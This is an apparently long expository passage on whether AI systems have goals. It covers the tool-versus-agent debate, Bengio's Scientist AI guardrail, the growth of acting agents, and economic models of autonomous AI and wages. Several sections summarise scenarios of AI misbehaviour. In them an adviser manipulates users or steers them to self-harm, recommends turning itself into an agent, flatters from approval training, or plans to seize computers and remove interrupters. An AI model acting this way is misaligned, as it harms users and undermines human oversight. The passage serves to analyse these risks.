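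A more persuasive objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might look only for something yellow, and find cheese because nothing else in the grid is yellow. A perfect probe would find "yellow" in its brain, but researchers would have to examine the grid to learn that the mouse was in effect searching for cheese. Similarly, a probe of the refund agent might find a pattern for "the customer has stopped writing". Whether that amounts to a goal of satisfying customers depends on why they stop. A system may not even need to represent its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task without separately representing the goal.

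Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations, which requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the systems. They don't object to using the measures as rough tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

### Choosing and understanding

A system that behaves as if it had a goal, and represents that goal, may still lack something that people have when they pursue goals. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in 1976 that such a system would lack the capacity to choose. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he held that deciding is a computation, which people can ultimately program, while choosing is a product of judgment and can take in emotions and other things that nobody can calculate. He concluded that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will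 always lack compassion and wisdom.

Weizenbaum's sense of "choose" is narrower than the everyday one, in which a route planner chooses a road. It contains a claim about machines and a claim about what we should hand over to them. The claim about machines assumes that human judgment is not a kind of calculation, which many of his opponents would deny. A language model also responds to things that nobody has put into numbers. If the customer mentions that the cracked kettle was a present for a dying parent, the refund agent will probably write a different letter. Weizenbaum could reply that the agent would do so without feeling compassion, and that the feeling matters to the customer even if the letter is the same. That reply doesn't depend on what machines can calculate, so his moral claim could hold even if he was wrong about judgment.

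Under Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing, people too can decide rather than choose, as when an official awards benefits by adding up points on a form. *The Limits of Computation*, which rereads his book in the light of ChatGPT, quotes his view that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" pressures already present in society.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that machines have agency but not intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) holds that language models use statistics on the form of texts to do what people do by understanding their meaning. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice of a talk he gave, describes the result as a "decoupling" of successful agency from intelligence. In a conversation in Public Seminar (2025), he discussed why solving a puzzle is not the same as understanding it.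 On this view, the refund agent can settle a complaint fairly without understanding what fairness is.

This position makes it possible to study what these systems do without first settling whether they think. But if no amount of success counts as evidence of understanding, Floridi needs to explain what would. The map in GPT-OSS-20B shows that the model turned text into a rough picture of what the text described. This doesn't settle whether the model understood the text, which was already laid out like the grid, so the model may have built the picture from the text's form alone. One could also object that the agency is not free of intelligence, since a person wrote the request and may check the result.

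### Assigned goals, in agents and employees

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, argue that genuine agency requires goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning to be internal to the system. They call existing products *agentic*, meaning that their competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around a model, and reserve *agentive* for systems whose capabilities arise from inside. They use "workflow" more broadly than Anthropic's guide does, since even an agent that selects every step may depend on the program around it. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes a similar problem and proposes an internal drive that would influence what a system keeps pursuing, but does not test the complete design.

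By this standard the refund agent has no goal of its own. The manager wrote the goal into its prompt, and the agent loop determines when it stops.

Having a task that someone else assigned doesn't disqualify a system from being an agent. Suppose the shop hires a clerk for the same work. The manager assigns the goal, a handbook limits what the clerk may pay, and the shift ends at five. Almost every reason given for denying that the system is an agent also applies to the clerk, yet nobody would conclude that the clerk is not an agent.

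Xing and colleagues could answer that the clerk has absorbed the task and keeps learning from it, whereas the agent's version is in a prompt. In a passage of their paper that Downes (2026) quotes, they call for systems that learn continuously from both real and simulated experience. Such learning would make the agent more like the clerk, but it wouldn't make the goal any more the agent's own. If the shop trained "resolve complaints fairly at low cost" into the model's weights and deleted it from the prompt, the goal would be inside the system but would still come from the manager.

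Tracing goals to their origin doesn't help much either, because people also get theirs from outside. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes agents whose identity and memory are text files that anyone with access can edit. It also notes that the human sense of self begins with other people, who name children and hold them responsible before the children have one.

An agent's goals can also come from sources other than its user. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) treats the source of goals and tasks as a central part of autonomy, and an agent that breaks a large goal into smaller ones supplies some of them itself. For example, nobody told the refund agent to get a photograph. Other goals come from the developer. Everitt and colleagues compare the goals that developers train into models, such as being helpful and honest, with the background goals that people bring to any task, such as saving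 energy. The pull of the useless key came from neither the prompt nor, presumably, any developer's intention. Some choices may have no deliberate source. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adds a feature to a program and thereby determines how long the feature will keep people's data, although nobody may have considered the question.

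A manager can find out which goals depend on the instructions by changing the instructions. If "at low cost" becomes "keep every customer" and the agent starts paying more, the concern with cost came from the manager. The clerk would pay more too, but would still want to be paid on Friday and to get home in the evening. The clerk weighs the job against those wants and may ask for a raise or leave. The agent may also keep something when the instructions change, such as a refusal to lie to customers that its developer trained into it. The developer could remove that refusal by retraining the model, whereas an employer would have to persuade the clerk to care about different things.

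## Whether AI can be kept as an adviser

A developer who can't be sure what goals a system has learned could decide not to let it act. The system would work out a plan and show it to a person, who could follow it, change it or ignore it. Writers on AI have disagreed since 2012 about whether people could keep very capable systems in this role. They disagree about how hard it is to get safe advice, and about whether anyone would settle for advice when a rival's system both makes plans and carries them out.

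### Showing a plan instead of executing it

Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities. One charity he looked at, the Singularity Institute, hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goal. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, and his model for it was Google Maps. In outline, such a system has two steps:

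1. Calculate which action would best achieve a stated result, given the existing data.
2. Show the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives.

An agent takes the same first step but then executes the action. Karnofsky called the system that only shows its plan a "tool", but in the terms used here it is an adviser.

Karnofsky suspected, without being very confident, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, a programmer can write the scoring and leave out the execution. Nearly all existing software could work this way, so he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people in all areas, to do the same by default.

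One objection was that a system may need new data to score its options, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that the system could explain which data it needed and let people decide whether to collect it. People could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible, but each review they drop makes the adviser a little more like an agent, and the proposal sets no limit on how many they can drop.

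### Why good advice is hard to specify

The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He listed four parts of the scheme that Karnofsky had left unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the effects of actions, finding a good plan without trying every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user. An agent would also need the first three, so taking away its power to act removes less of the difficulty than it seems to.

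Finding the plan is hard even when anyone can check the result. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For harder problems, a planner will have to settle for a good-enough plan. Which one it finds will depend on its search method as well as the user's goal.

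Explaining the advice is a bigger problem for Karnofsky. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, its users may be unable to confirm that the resulting protein folds as predicted. The designers could require plans that people understand, but then they need a measure of understanding, and the system may do well on that measure in ways they didn't intend. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Armstrong (2012) made a similar point about summaries in *Tools versus agents*. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan to alter people's minds until they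 agree could get the top score.

In all these examples, a system chooses its words for their effect on the listener. Google Maps, by contrast, draws every route in the same format, regardless of how the driver will react. A fixed format leaves little room for manipulation, but it wouldn't help anyone understand a new drug. Karnofsky's proposal therefore works best for plans that are easy to display, which are mostly plans that people could check themselves.

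Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually acts as an adviser. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for anyone's approval. People notice the small part of software that does wait for their approval.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Even a perfectly safe AI adviser might lose out to systems that act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argued, partly on economic grounds, that competition would push people towards agents whatever designers preferred.

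The first is that people are slow. Suppose the refund agent takes a minute to prepare a payment and a clerk takes another minute to approve it. Even an infinitely fast model could only halve the total time. In general:

largest possible speed-up = total time ÷ time the person takes

The second premise is that people eventually add little to the decision. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first picked most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. The third premise is that users want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to get to the destination and would prefer not to have to drive.

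Gwern concluded that people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, while allowing that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down. A simple calculation suggests where advisers can hold out. A check is worth its cost when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

If the refund agent makes a mistake in 2% of payments, the clerk catches half the mistakes and each check costs a dollar, checking pays only if the average mistake costs more than $100. With a better model that makes a mistake in 0.2% of payments, the break-even cost rises to $1,000. It rises further if clerks stop paying attention and catch fewer mistakes. So the pressure Gwern describes is real, but it should remove people from small refunds long before it removes them from large purchases.

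### Choosing what to compute, learn and observe

Gwern's more surprising claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than advisers. One argument for this is nearly a matter of definition. An agent can behave like an adviser by only communicating, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best adviser. Gwern grants that the two could be equally good. The argument also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

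The rest of the case is that a system learns and reasons better if it can make choices along the way:

- *What to compute.* A network can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, and spend longer on hard questions than on easy ones.
- *What to learn from.* Suppose a kettle maker wants to know, to within one degree, where in a range of 1,000 degrees a glaze cracks. Testing the midpoint and then halving the remaining range each time takes ten tests. Tests at random temperatures would take something like a thousand.
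- *What to observe.* A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees the result and adjusts can make progress.

Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, which became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it met positions that no human game had contained. Gwern concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build and can take much more computing to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder.

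The examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Gwern draws. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine changes nothing outside the computer and can still just show its answer to a person. Karnofsky's adviser could make all the choices in the first item and most of those in the second. Even AlphaGo got its experience on a simulated board. Only observing the real world requires acting in it, and people can often carry out the tests an adviser suggests, although more slowly. The argument is strong against systems that passively absorb whatever data they receive, but much weaker against advisers.

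However, allowing all this internal choice is risky. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently powerful search for plans may find one that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt.

### Advice that changes what people do

YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a person would watch next. According to Gwern's essay, it then began to use reinforcement learning, which accounts for what viewers do after a recommendation. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering familiar videos.

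YouTube's system only advises, since viewers choose every video. But it selects recommendations for their effect on viewers, and it would presumably select different ones if viewers reacted differently. It could therefore pass the causal test for agency even though it acts only through people. Gwern suspects that Google Maps is a similar "secret agent", which Google tunes for traffic and advertising revenue by testing changes on its users.

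Stuart Armstrong described another way for advice to lead to agency in *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014). He imagined asking an adviser for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the adviser itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the adviser into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which might just lead people to consult the system constantly and always do as it recommends.

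Telling a system to do a limited task and stop, which some readers raised as an objection, doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan to build an agent before it stops. A better defence is to restrict which plans it considers. A route planner compares roads, so it can't recommend being turned into an agent. Armstrong's argument applies only to an adviser general enough to consider itself as a means, and the owner would still have to accept the plan.

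### Bounded services and trained predictors

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) thinking of very capable AI as a growing collection of services, rather than assuming it would be one system with one goal. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes each service as performing a specific task and delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A drug company might buy one service that proposes molecules and another that predicts their side effects, and neither would need to have finding a cure as its goal.

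The collection of services becomes general because AI can also automate the tasks involved in developing new services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". Customers could still buy an agent. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress in AI depends on them.

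Language models only partly fit this picture. Companies sell them as services that answer a request and stop, but a single model now handles tasks that Drexler expected to divide among many narrow systems. Their training better supports his claim about progress. Developers of early chatbots used nearly all their computing to train a model to predict the next word in a fixed body of text, and comparatively little to turn that model into a product. On this view, most of a model's intelligence comes from static data, and agency is a small addition.

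If that is right, an adviser can be nearly as capable as an agent, contrary to what Gwern argued, but anyone with a capable adviser can also turn it into an agent with little extra training. Developers have since put far more reinforcement learning into their models, so the extra training is no longer so small. Training on text also doesn't guarantee a neutral predictor. Gwern had thought the danger of agents arising inside advisers was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

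### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor that doesn't take on the goals of the people it learns from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the design Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Researchers could consult it and use it to help build more powerful AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

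Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the mathematics of the design, which has two main safeguards.

Most text in the training data records what somebody said, and the system learns from it as such. It would learn from a refund desk's records only that a customer wrote on a certain day that a kettle had arrived cracked. It treats the claim that the kettle was cracked as a separate statement and assigns it a probability. It likewise treats people's threats, boasts and ambitions as facts to explain instead of examples to copy.

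The other is in the training. The predictor starts from prior probabilities P₀ and revises them in the light of *n* records, Dₙ. For a question *y* in a context *x*, its answer Q should come close to the correct revision:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what happens after anyone reads the answer, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. YouTube's training lacks it, and so does training chatbots on people's approval, which can teach them to flatter. An answer can still affect the world, for instance if a forecast sways an election, so the 2025 paper suggests asking for forecasts of an imagined world in which the system has no influence.

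The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, using log-odds. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If harm has a 1% probability after an answer and 0.1% after silence, the log-odds are −4.6 and −6.9, so answering raises them by 2.3. The system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a limit its operators set. The operators also have to specify which harms to ask about, so part of Yudkowsky's problem remains.

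Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor could get serious harm past the guardrail only by underestimating the risk in many answers in a coordinated way. Nothing in the training rewards such patterns, and they argue that these patterns are rare among the predictors that training could produce. The proof has to assume this rarity, which is its weak point. For example, a single flaw in how a network represents people might distort thousands of answers in the same direction.

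The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the predictor. The paper specifies what converting text into records must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. LawZero's *Research* lists its work so far, which is mostly theory and some experiments on other organisations' open models. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and testing the system's core components at scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes current research on agentic extensions, in which separate code takes the actions and the predictor checks them.

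### From reading to acting

Meanwhile, other developers have been giving AI models more ways to act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 software functions that programmers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Stein had a language model sort the functions by what they let an agent do. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with about 80% of the labels.

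| Kind of function | Example | Share of functions published | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Functions that act rose from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% by the end. Among functions from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from functions that let a model operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of collections that include payment functions grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

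A download shows that someone installed a collection of functions, not that a model called them. Stein could match only about a fifth of the collections to download records, and had to assume that each installation used every function in the collection equally. The downloads also slightly overrepresent software developers. Functions for IT work made up 90% of downloads, compared with 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a site that lists such functions. Even so, the direction of the change is clear, because the share more than doubled under the same method of counting.

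The figures can't show whether a person or the agent decides. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which functions it has. Some of these agents may need a person's approval before they act, although experienced users of coding agents often turn that requirement off.

Agents that act are also available to people who don't write software. For example, Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, can book flights. Stein cites figures for July to October 2025 in which computing and mathematical work made up about 30% of queries to Comet, a much smaller share than in the downloads.

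### Which predictions have held

Gwern was right that people would build agents and that users would want them. Karnofsky seems to have been wrong to expect that advanced AI would act as an adviser by default. He did consider that people might build agents in a race for power, but he thought security measures were the way to stop them.

Advisers may still be able to compete. Karnofsky also said that an AI could be extremely useful without acting, and early chatbots that only answered questions bore this out. The popularity of agents shows that many people prefer to have a task done for them, which is Gwern's third economic premise. It is weaker evidence that keeping people involved slows agents down too much to be worthwhile, since that depends on the task. It is little evidence that acting makes a system more intelligent. A good test of that claim would compare an agent with an adviser that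 had equally good data and computing. Scientist AI might allow that comparison, but LawZero has yet to publish a full system.

Armstrong's prediction is also untested in its strict form. Developers connected language models to email and bank accounts for commercial reasons, without an AI adviser persuading them to do it.

Companies can run their own comparison by giving the same model the same work with and without a person approving its actions. The time saved will be obvious within days, but rare, serious errors are much harder to measure. If an agent makes one such error in every 10,000 tasks, a company that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

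## Effects on jobs, wages and firms

If a company lets an AI system act on its own instead of only advising, it no longer needs people to approve the system's actions, so this choice also affects employment and wages. Economists already had an account of how software affects jobs, but it described tools that carry out instructions.

### Tasks that people can write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine because an engineer can specify what to do at every reading. Deciphering the handwriting on cheques was repetitive work for bank clerks, but it was not routine in this sense because nobody could state the rules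 the clerks used. This kind of knowledge is called tacit, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by writing that "we can know more than we can tell".

The distinction resembles Simon's between programmed and non-programmed decisions, and Autor and colleagues credit Simon with introducing many of their ideas. They added prices. In their model, output Q depends on routine labour L_R, computers C and nonroutine labour L_N:

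Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

The model adds routine labour and computers together because either can do the same work. Pay for a unit of routine work therefore can't stay above the price of the computing that would replace it. Suppose β is 0.5 and this price falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Pay for routine work also halves. Businesses then use four times as much routine input for each unit of nonroutine work. This makes nonroutine work more productive, just as a lawyer who can search past cases quickly can give better advice, and its pay doubles from 0.50 to 1.00.

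Autor and colleagues tested the model on American jobs from 1960 to 1998, using official descriptions of what each occupation involved. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more analysis and communication. This shift was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, and it was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s. The model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Because the study was not a controlled experiment, other causes may have contributed. But tasks also changed among workers with the same level of education, which makes the change hard to attribute mainly to a better-educated workforce.

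### Skills that nobody has to write down

This account assumes that someone has to write the rules. Autor and colleagues described the need for explicit instructions as "a binding constraint" at the time, and noted that pattern-recognition software had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included reading handwriting and driving through city traffic. Machines now do both after learning from examples, although nobody can yet write down all the rules for either task.

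So whether anyone could write out the procedure for the work no longer predicts whose pay cheap computing will reduce. We would have to add some computers to nonroutine labour in the equation as well, and nonroutine workers would then face the same competition as routine ones.

The model's premise failed because systems could learn, not because they could choose actions. A neural network that reads the amount on a cheque and passes it to a clerk may have no goal, yet it does a task that, under the model, only people could do. Whether a system can also work without the clerk affects pay separately.

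### Workers who ask and solvers who answer

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models how AI affects jobs, wages and firms. Each person has a level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1. Problems have random difficulties over the same range, and a person solves any problem whose difficulty is below their knowledge, so someone with *z* = 0.6 solves 60% of problems. Each solved problem produces one unit of output. Knowledge is tacit, so nobody can sort the problems in advance and send each to the right person.

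People can work alone or form a firm with two layers. In such a firm, workers take problems as they come and refer the ones they can't solve to a solver. A question takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers *n* that one solver can serve follows from:

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

If workers solve 60% of problems and a question takes half a unit of time, each worker uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the solver's time, so one solver can serve five workers. If the solver can solve 90% of problems, the firm solves 90% of its five problems, an output of 4.5. The same six people working alone would produce 5 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9. The firm produces more because the solver spends no time on problems that the workers can handle.

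Workers who know more ask for help less often, so a solver can serve more of them. If workers have a knowledge level of 0.8, one solver could serve ten. Able workers are therefore most valuable to able solvers, and the two end up working together. Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with knowledge spread evenly across the population and *h* = 0.5. In this example, before AI arrives, the least knowledgeable 76% of people are workers and the other 24% are solvers.

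### AI that works alone

In the model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. A company can run as many copies of an agent as it can rent computers for, whereas a human expert can be in only one place at a time. An autonomous AI can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can, including working alone. Ide and Talamàs assume there are more agents than people could ever work with, so some agents do work alone, and what one produces that way sets the rent for all of them. An agent that solves 42.5% of problems would produce 0.425 by itself, so it rents for 0.425.

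Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before it arrived. If a basic AI solves 42.5% of problems, the most knowledgeable person, who can solve all of them, can now supervise about 3.5 agents. Together they solve all 3.5 problems. The person pays about 1.5 in rent for the agents and keeps 2.0, compared with 1.58 before AI. The best solvers therefore switch from supervising human workers to supervising AI agents, and former workers take over as solvers for the remaining human workers. The share of people who are solvers rises from 24% to 47%.

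The workers who remain get worse help. A worker who can solve no problems alone used to ask someone who could solve 76% of them, but now has to ask someone who can solve 53%. The new solver takes a smaller share of the output, but the difference doesn't make up for the worse help, and the worker's income falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

An advanced AI, with the knowledge of a former solver, instead moves solvers who know less than it does back to routine work. If it can solve 85% of problems, it answers questions more cheaply than people with the same knowledge used to, and the share of people who are solvers falls to 15%. The person who can solve nothing alone now shares an AI solver with one other worker. Each produces 0.85, pays half the AI's rent and keeps 0.425, which is more than before AI. With these numbers, the least knowledgeable people start to gain once the AI can solve about 71% of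 problems.

A person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because the AI is a perfect substitute for them. The most knowledgeable people gain, and so do the least knowledgeable if the AI is good enough.

### AI that only assists

A non-autonomous AI corresponds to an adviser because it can answer workers' questions but can't take on a problem itself. There are more AI agents than workers with questions, so much of the computing power stands idle and its rent falls to zero. A worker who can solve nothing alone can therefore ask an AI that solves 42.5% of problems and keep the full expected output of 0.425.

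The model's equations give these incomes for the same population:

| | Person who can solve nothing alone | Average person | Person who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| AI solves 42.5%, autonomous | 0.27 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| AI solves 42.5%, only assists | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| AI solves 85%, autonomous | 0.43 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| AI solves 85%, only assists | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.24 |

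The least knowledgeable workers do best with AI that only assists, because it helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable workers do best with autonomous AI, which handles routine work for them. AI that only assists does not do this routine work, and it can replace them as a source of advice.

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because agents that would otherwise be idle also produce something. But some of that output is rent paid to the owners of the computers, which the table leaves out. With the better AI, the average person earns less if the AI is autonomous than if it is not (0.71 against 0.87), even though the economy produces far more. How much this matters depends on who owns the computers.

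Ide and Talamàs use the difference between assistants and autonomous AI to explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. In one large company's customer-support centre, an assistant that suggested replies made less skilled staff much more productive and barely affected experienced ones. Several other experiments, which also tested assistants, found that AI helped the least skilled workers most. By contrast, one analysis found that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell and those for executives rose, as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts for a basic autonomous AI.

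ChatGPT could only answer questions in 2022, so if it reduced the demand for junior staff, it probably did so by letting other people do the juniors' work. A senior lawyer who gets a chatbot to draft a memo is using it as an adviser, but the chatbot has still taken the job of the junior lawyer who would have drafted it. Knowing that a system only advises its user therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will replace someone else.

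### Limits on autonomy

In this model, a law that restricted AI to giving advice would raise the incomes of the least knowledgeable people and reduce total output. Ide and Talamàs present this as a trade-off for governments but don't estimate its size. A government could also allow autonomous AI and tax the owners of computers to compensate those who lose, but the model doesn't include taxes.

The effect of a limit would differ between countries. Where people know more or communicate more easily, it takes more knowledge to be a problem-solver. The same autonomous AI may then count as basic in a rich country, where it pushes people towards problem-solving, and as advanced in a poorer one, where it pushes them towards routine work.

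Most real limits are milder than a ban on working alone. A rule might instead require a person to approve everything an agent does. If each approval takes as long as answering a question, the approver spends that time on every problem instead of only the exceptions, so the time constraint becomes *h* × *n* = 1. With *h* = 0.5, one person can oversee two agents, however capable they are. Without the rule, the same person could supervise about 13 agents that solve 85% of problems. This gap widens as the AI improves, even though people then have less to correct.

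The model doesn't depend on whether a system selects its actions. Like a worker in the model, the refund script from the first section settles small claims itself and leaves the rest to the staff. An agent that settled the same share of claims at the same cost would have the same effect on wages. But a script can settle only claims that someone anticipated, whereas an agent may settle many more.

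Several assumptions carry these results:

- *Work never runs out.* There are always more problems than people and agents can take on, so nobody is unemployed. If computing power outgrows the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.
- *Computing power is abundant.* People's time is what limits how many of them work with AI. If computing were scarce, its owners could charge more.
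- *There is one AI.* Companies all rent the best one, although weaker models can survive if they are much cheaper to run.
- *The AI doesn't know everything.* If it could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would lose.
- *Firms have two layers.* With more layers, an advanced AI that only assists could help top experts, because their workers would ask the AI first. Ide and Talamàs find that the experts would still prefer autonomous AI.
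- *Knowledge is fixed.* Nobody learns from doing routine work, so the model can't include what happens to future solvers if AI takes that work.

The assumption about unemployment matters most for the conclusions about wages. Without it, autonomous AI could leave the least knowledgeable workers unemployed rather than worse paid.

### More than one kind of knowledge

The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale, so whichever knows more can solve every problem the other can. Real AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) studies what happens when a problem requires two kinds of knowledge, with people stronger in one and AI stronger in the other.

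Suppose the refund agent is better than the clerk at finding the right clause in hundreds of suppliers' warranties, but the clerk is better at telling from a photograph whether a kettle cracked in the factory or was dropped later. A claim may need either skill or both, and often nobody knows which until they have worked on it. The agent tries each claim first and refers the ones it can't solve to the clerk. Each referred claim takes the clerk one unit of time, whether or not the clerk solves it, so the clerk's pay depends on the share solved.

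Now the agent gets better at judging photographs. This takes away some claims that the clerk used to solve, which reduces the clerk's value. But it also removes claims that neither could solve, because they needed both an obscure warranty and a careful look at the crack. The clerk used to waste time on these. Here are two possible outcomes for 100 claims, in both of which the agent learns to solve 20 more:

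| | Before | Most of the 20 were unsolved | Most of the 20 were the clerk's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent solves alone | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Clerk solves after the agent fails | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Nobody solves | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Clerk's success rate on referred claims | 50% | 63% | 38% |

The clerk's pay rises in the middle column, even though fewer claims need a person. In general, pay rises if the clerk had been solving a smaller share of the newly automated claims than of all referred claims.

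This benefit of better AI also depends on the agent and the clerk being unable to combine what they know. If the agent could already find the warranty and hand it to the clerk, the clerk would have been solving the claims that needed both skills. Improving the agent would then only take claims away from the clerk, and the clerk's pay would fall.

These results make the labels "basic" and "advanced" less useful, because the labels have no clear meaning when neither side knows more overall. The results don't overturn the earlier conclusion about inequality, because everyone in the newer model has the same knowledge, which leaves no more and less knowledgeable people to compare.

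A common measure of what people contribute is the gap between the results of AI alone and those of a person and AI together. But this gap can shrink while the person becomes more valuable, as it does for the clerk in the first two columns, where it falls from 30 claims to 25. Ide and Talamàs cite an experiment with more than 500 professionals in which larger models did better alone, but the results of people working with them stayed fairly flat. That narrowing gap doesn't establish that the people were becoming less useful.

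### Young workers since 2022

The largest of three recent studies of AI and employment, the American paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and followed each group from November 2022 to June 2026.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of jobs. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The decline came from companies hiring fewer young people for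 these jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to separate uses of AI that replace work from uses that assist it. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, which links tasks to occupations and records whether each conversation automates a task or complements the person doing it. Young people's employment fell in occupations with the highest share of automating use, but not in those with the highest share of complementary use. In a calculation that included both kinds of use and overall use, a typical difference between occupations in automating use (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percentage points for the youngest workers. Complementary use was associated with a small rise for workers over 40.

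This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it doesn't match the distinction in Ide and Talamàs's model. The main results use ordinary users' chatbot conversations from early 2025. Someone who asks Claude to write a whole report and copies the answer counts as automating, although Claude has only produced text for a person to use. The data also describe how people in general use Claude for an occupation's tasks, not what the employers in the payroll records did.

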